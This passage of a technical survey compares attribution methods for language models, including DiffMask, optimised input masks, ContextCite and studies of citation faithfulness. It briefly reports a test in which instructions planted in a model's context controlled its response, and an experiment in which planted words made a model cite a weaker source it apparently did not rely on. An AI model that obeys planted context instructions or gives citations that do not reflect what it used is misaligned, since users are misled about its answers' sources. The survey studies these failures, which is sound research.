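DiffMask's score is perfect to two decimal places, but De Cao and colleagues designed both the task and the network, and they chose the first layer so that they could define the ground truth. Their definition suits DiffMask because it is based on which vectors the network can recognise as irrelevant at a given layer, which is what DiffMask's classifiers learn to predict. The other methods estimate which vectors the network needed to produce a particular answer. The result is good evidence that DiffMask avoids hindsight bias when a layer cleanly separates relevant from irrelevant inputs, but it doesn't establish how accurate DiffMask is on ordinary language.

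DiffMask also showed where in the network this separation happens. Using only the original digit vectors, the classifiers kept every digit, because nothing yet indicated which two mattered. After the first layer, they dropped all digits except the two being compared.

### Reading the gates layer by layer on SQuAD

De Cao and colleagues then applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT model that answers SQuAD questions. The classifiers usually dropped conjunctions and prepositions by the first layer, but kept proper nouns until after the 14th. In the question about the Broncos, they dropped "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team stayed, only after 13 to 16 layers. They kept words from the question longer than words from the passage.

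On average across the layers, the gates stayed open on the question, on "practice" in both sentences and on every name that could have been the answer. These words are a more believable explanation of how a model chooses between two places than "Stanford University" alone. In the higher layers, DiffMask masked more than 95% of the words and still preserved over 90% of the model's predictions.

When BERT answered wrongly, the classifiers still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still among the model's candidates. But the classifiers tend to keep names, and most SQuAD answers are nouns or names, so we would need the rate for other names in the same passages to know whether 60% is high.

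They also describe a dropped word as one the model "knows" it can ignore, but the classifiers show only that a layer's vectors contain enough information to predict whether a word can be ignored. BERT's later layers may not use that information, and may still process "Santa Clara Marriott" after layer 16.

### Optimising a mask for one text

More recent work again fits a separate mask to each text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) gives every word a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much it is blended with a padding token, which the model has learned to ignore. Gradient descent adjusts the values so that the kept words give a high score for the chosen class and the removed words give a low one. A size penalty favours short selections.

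Each word's weight also spreads to its neighbours, so that phrases are selected instead of isolated words. A word at distance d receives a share of exp(−d²/σ), where σ is adjustable. With σ = 4, the next word receives 78% of the weight and the one after it 37%.

This method agreed better with human-marked text in film reviews than the alternatives did. The table also gives sufficiency, where lower is better, and comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Shapley sampling adds words in random order and records how much each word changes the output.

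| Method | Agreement with human-marked words (F1) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients, better variant | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Shapley sampling scored best on both faithfulness measures and among the lowest on agreement with people. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the method works much like the two faithfulness measures, so its high scores on them are unsurprising.

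Fitting a mask to each text brings back the risk of hindsight bias, even if the removed words are also scored. In the row 8 3 1 8 5, a mask could keep only the first 8. That 8 alone supports the answer "more 8s than 1s", and the removed digits don't, because they contain one 8 and one 1. The mask would satisfy both conditions while hiding two of the three digits that the network counted.

### Removing passages from a language model's context

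A language model often answers from a long context of retrieved documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which sentences in that context led to the answer. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability p of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model that predicts ln(p/(1 − p)) from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model. An L1 penalty sets most weights to 0, so a few runs of the language model are enough. In one example, a context of 98 sentences needed only 32 runs.

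On the football story, suppose p is 0.95 when sentences 1 and 3 are both present and 1/6 otherwise. The transformed value is then about 2.9 or −1.6. Without the L1 penalty, the fitted weights would be about 2.3 for each of these sentences and 0 for Mary's. These weights rank the sentences correctly, but removing either supporting fact from the full story lowers the value by about 4.6, twice its weight, because a linear model can't represent two facts that work only together.

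ContextCite still predicts the effects of removing parts of the context well. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and average attention on three datasets, including HotpotQA. Average attention came close to it with the language model Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. In a separate test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context that controlled the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

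*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports how well ContextCite and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, predict the effects of removing random sets of sentences on HotpotQA. Across three language models, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.87 for ContextCite and 0.75 to 0.85 for AttriBoT. These figures favour ContextCite, which learns to predict exactly these effects, and they don't measure agreement with the supporting facts.

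In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared scores with labelled facts. Their method removes one sentence at a time and adds up how much the probabilities for each word of the answer change. They then check whether the sentence with the largest effect is a labelled one. On MuSiQue, another dataset of multi-step questions, they report an average improvement of about 10.7% over earlier methods, including ContextCite. Their method needs one run per sentence, or about 94 for a typical MuSiQue context, so ContextCite with 32 runs needs less computation there.

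Checking only the top sentence is a limited test for questions that need several facts, because a model could find the sentence containing the answer by a shortcut and still score a match. Methods that ignore the model can also score higher against labels. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources in conversations with AI agents, ContextCite found 41.6% of the labelled sources in one test, while matching texts by meaning found 59.3%. Similarity of meaning is a good guide to relevance, but it isn't evidence of what the model used.

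Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removal to train a more efficient method. They learn one coefficient for each attention head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of removing a source. Once trained, the method can explain new answers without any removals. They found it about as reliable as methods that perform many removals for each answer, and several times more efficient. Attention is therefore useful for predicting removal effects, even though raw averages of it are unreliable. But the method has the same limits as removal, including hindsight bias.

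### Passages the model already knows

Hindsight bias can arise with language models when a passage states a fact that the model also learned in training. Removing the passage may not change the answer, even if the model used the passage when it was present.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training language models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They gave the models questions with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. They applied four attribution methods before and after the training and compared the rankings of the passages. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods based on the probability of the answer also tended to fall after training.

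They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, reasoning that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. However, a model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage, and a lower score would then be correct. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it controls what the model knows but not whether it answers from memory or from the passage.

Another study suggests that models often do use the passage. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained classifiers to recognise whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When memory and context were each sufficient to produce the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If these attributions are correct, many passages that could be removed without changing the answer still contributed to it. But the attributions are also classifier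 predictions. A more direct test would be to change the fact in the passage and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Are the cited passages the ones the model used?

A language model can also cite its own sources. Wallat and colleagues found that planting a few words from an answer in another document could lead the model to cite that document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted words.

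In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the context.

Across four datasets, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases. The planted words must have caused these moves, because removing them restores the original context and the model always gives the same output for the same input. In another version, the planted words went into a passage from a different question. Without the words, models cited such passages only 0.2% of the time.

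Three agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers were no better. Their citations moved in 13.6% to 18.6% of cases on the dataset where the original model's citations moved most often. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so the training may have had a smaller effect.

The moved citations show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, even when a better source is available. Khan and Bhuyan treat each moved citation as unfaithful and conclude that about one in seven citations on questions about Wikipedia is unfaithful, but the test doesn't measure that rate. The added words make the new passage look more like support for the answer, so a model that cited the right source at first might still switch. And even when a citation stays in place, the model might have attached it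 after settling on the answer.

Deleting the cited passage would test the original citation more directly. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in training, rewarding a model for citing passages whose removal makes its statement less likely. Trinh and colleagues warn that such rewards can be misleading when the model has already learned the information in the passage.

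### Built-in gates and later explanations

The table compares gates with the main alternatives on what they establish, what they cost and which model they explain.

| Method | What it establishes | Accuracy lost | Computation per answer | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gates | Little without further tests | Depends on the penalty | One run | The gated network |
| Hard gates on raw text | The predictor did not read the removed text | Often several points | One run each of selector and predictor | The select-then-predict model |
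| Gradients, relevance propagation | An estimate of influence | None | One pass forwards and one backwards | The existing model |
| Leave-one-out | Whether one deletion changes the output | None | One extra run per sentence | The existing model |
| ContextCite | An estimate of the effects of deletion | None | 32 or more extra runs | The existing model |
| DiffMask | Which words the classifiers predict are unnecessary | None | One run plus small classifiers, after training | The existing model |
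| Optimised mask | A selection that gives a high score for the answer | None | Hundreds of passes, two to three minutes for BERT | The existing model |

Only hard gates restrict which words the predictor can read, whereas leave-one-out tests the effect of removing one input. Hard gates also avoid hindsight bias in the predictor because it never receives the removed words, but the selector may still have used them.

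Methods applied after training can detect failures that gates don't show. In the network that names the last place in the football story, leave-one-out would give sentence 1 a score of 0 even though its gate is open, and gradients and ContextCite would give it a score near 0. The low score could also come from hindsight bias, so the next step would be to rewrite sentence 1 and see whether the answer changes.

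Hard gates reduce accuracy when the selector chooses badly. Methods applied after training leave the model's answers unchanged, but they must repeat their computation for every explanation. DiffMask is an exception, because most of its computation goes into training the classifiers.

The last column may matter most to someone who already uses a particular language model. A select-then-predict model can show which text its predictor received, but it is a different model from the one they use and may reach the same answer in a different way. Leave-one-out works on the model they already use, even if the provider doesn't reveal its weights or probabilities. A user can delete a passage, ask the question again several times and see whether the answer changes.
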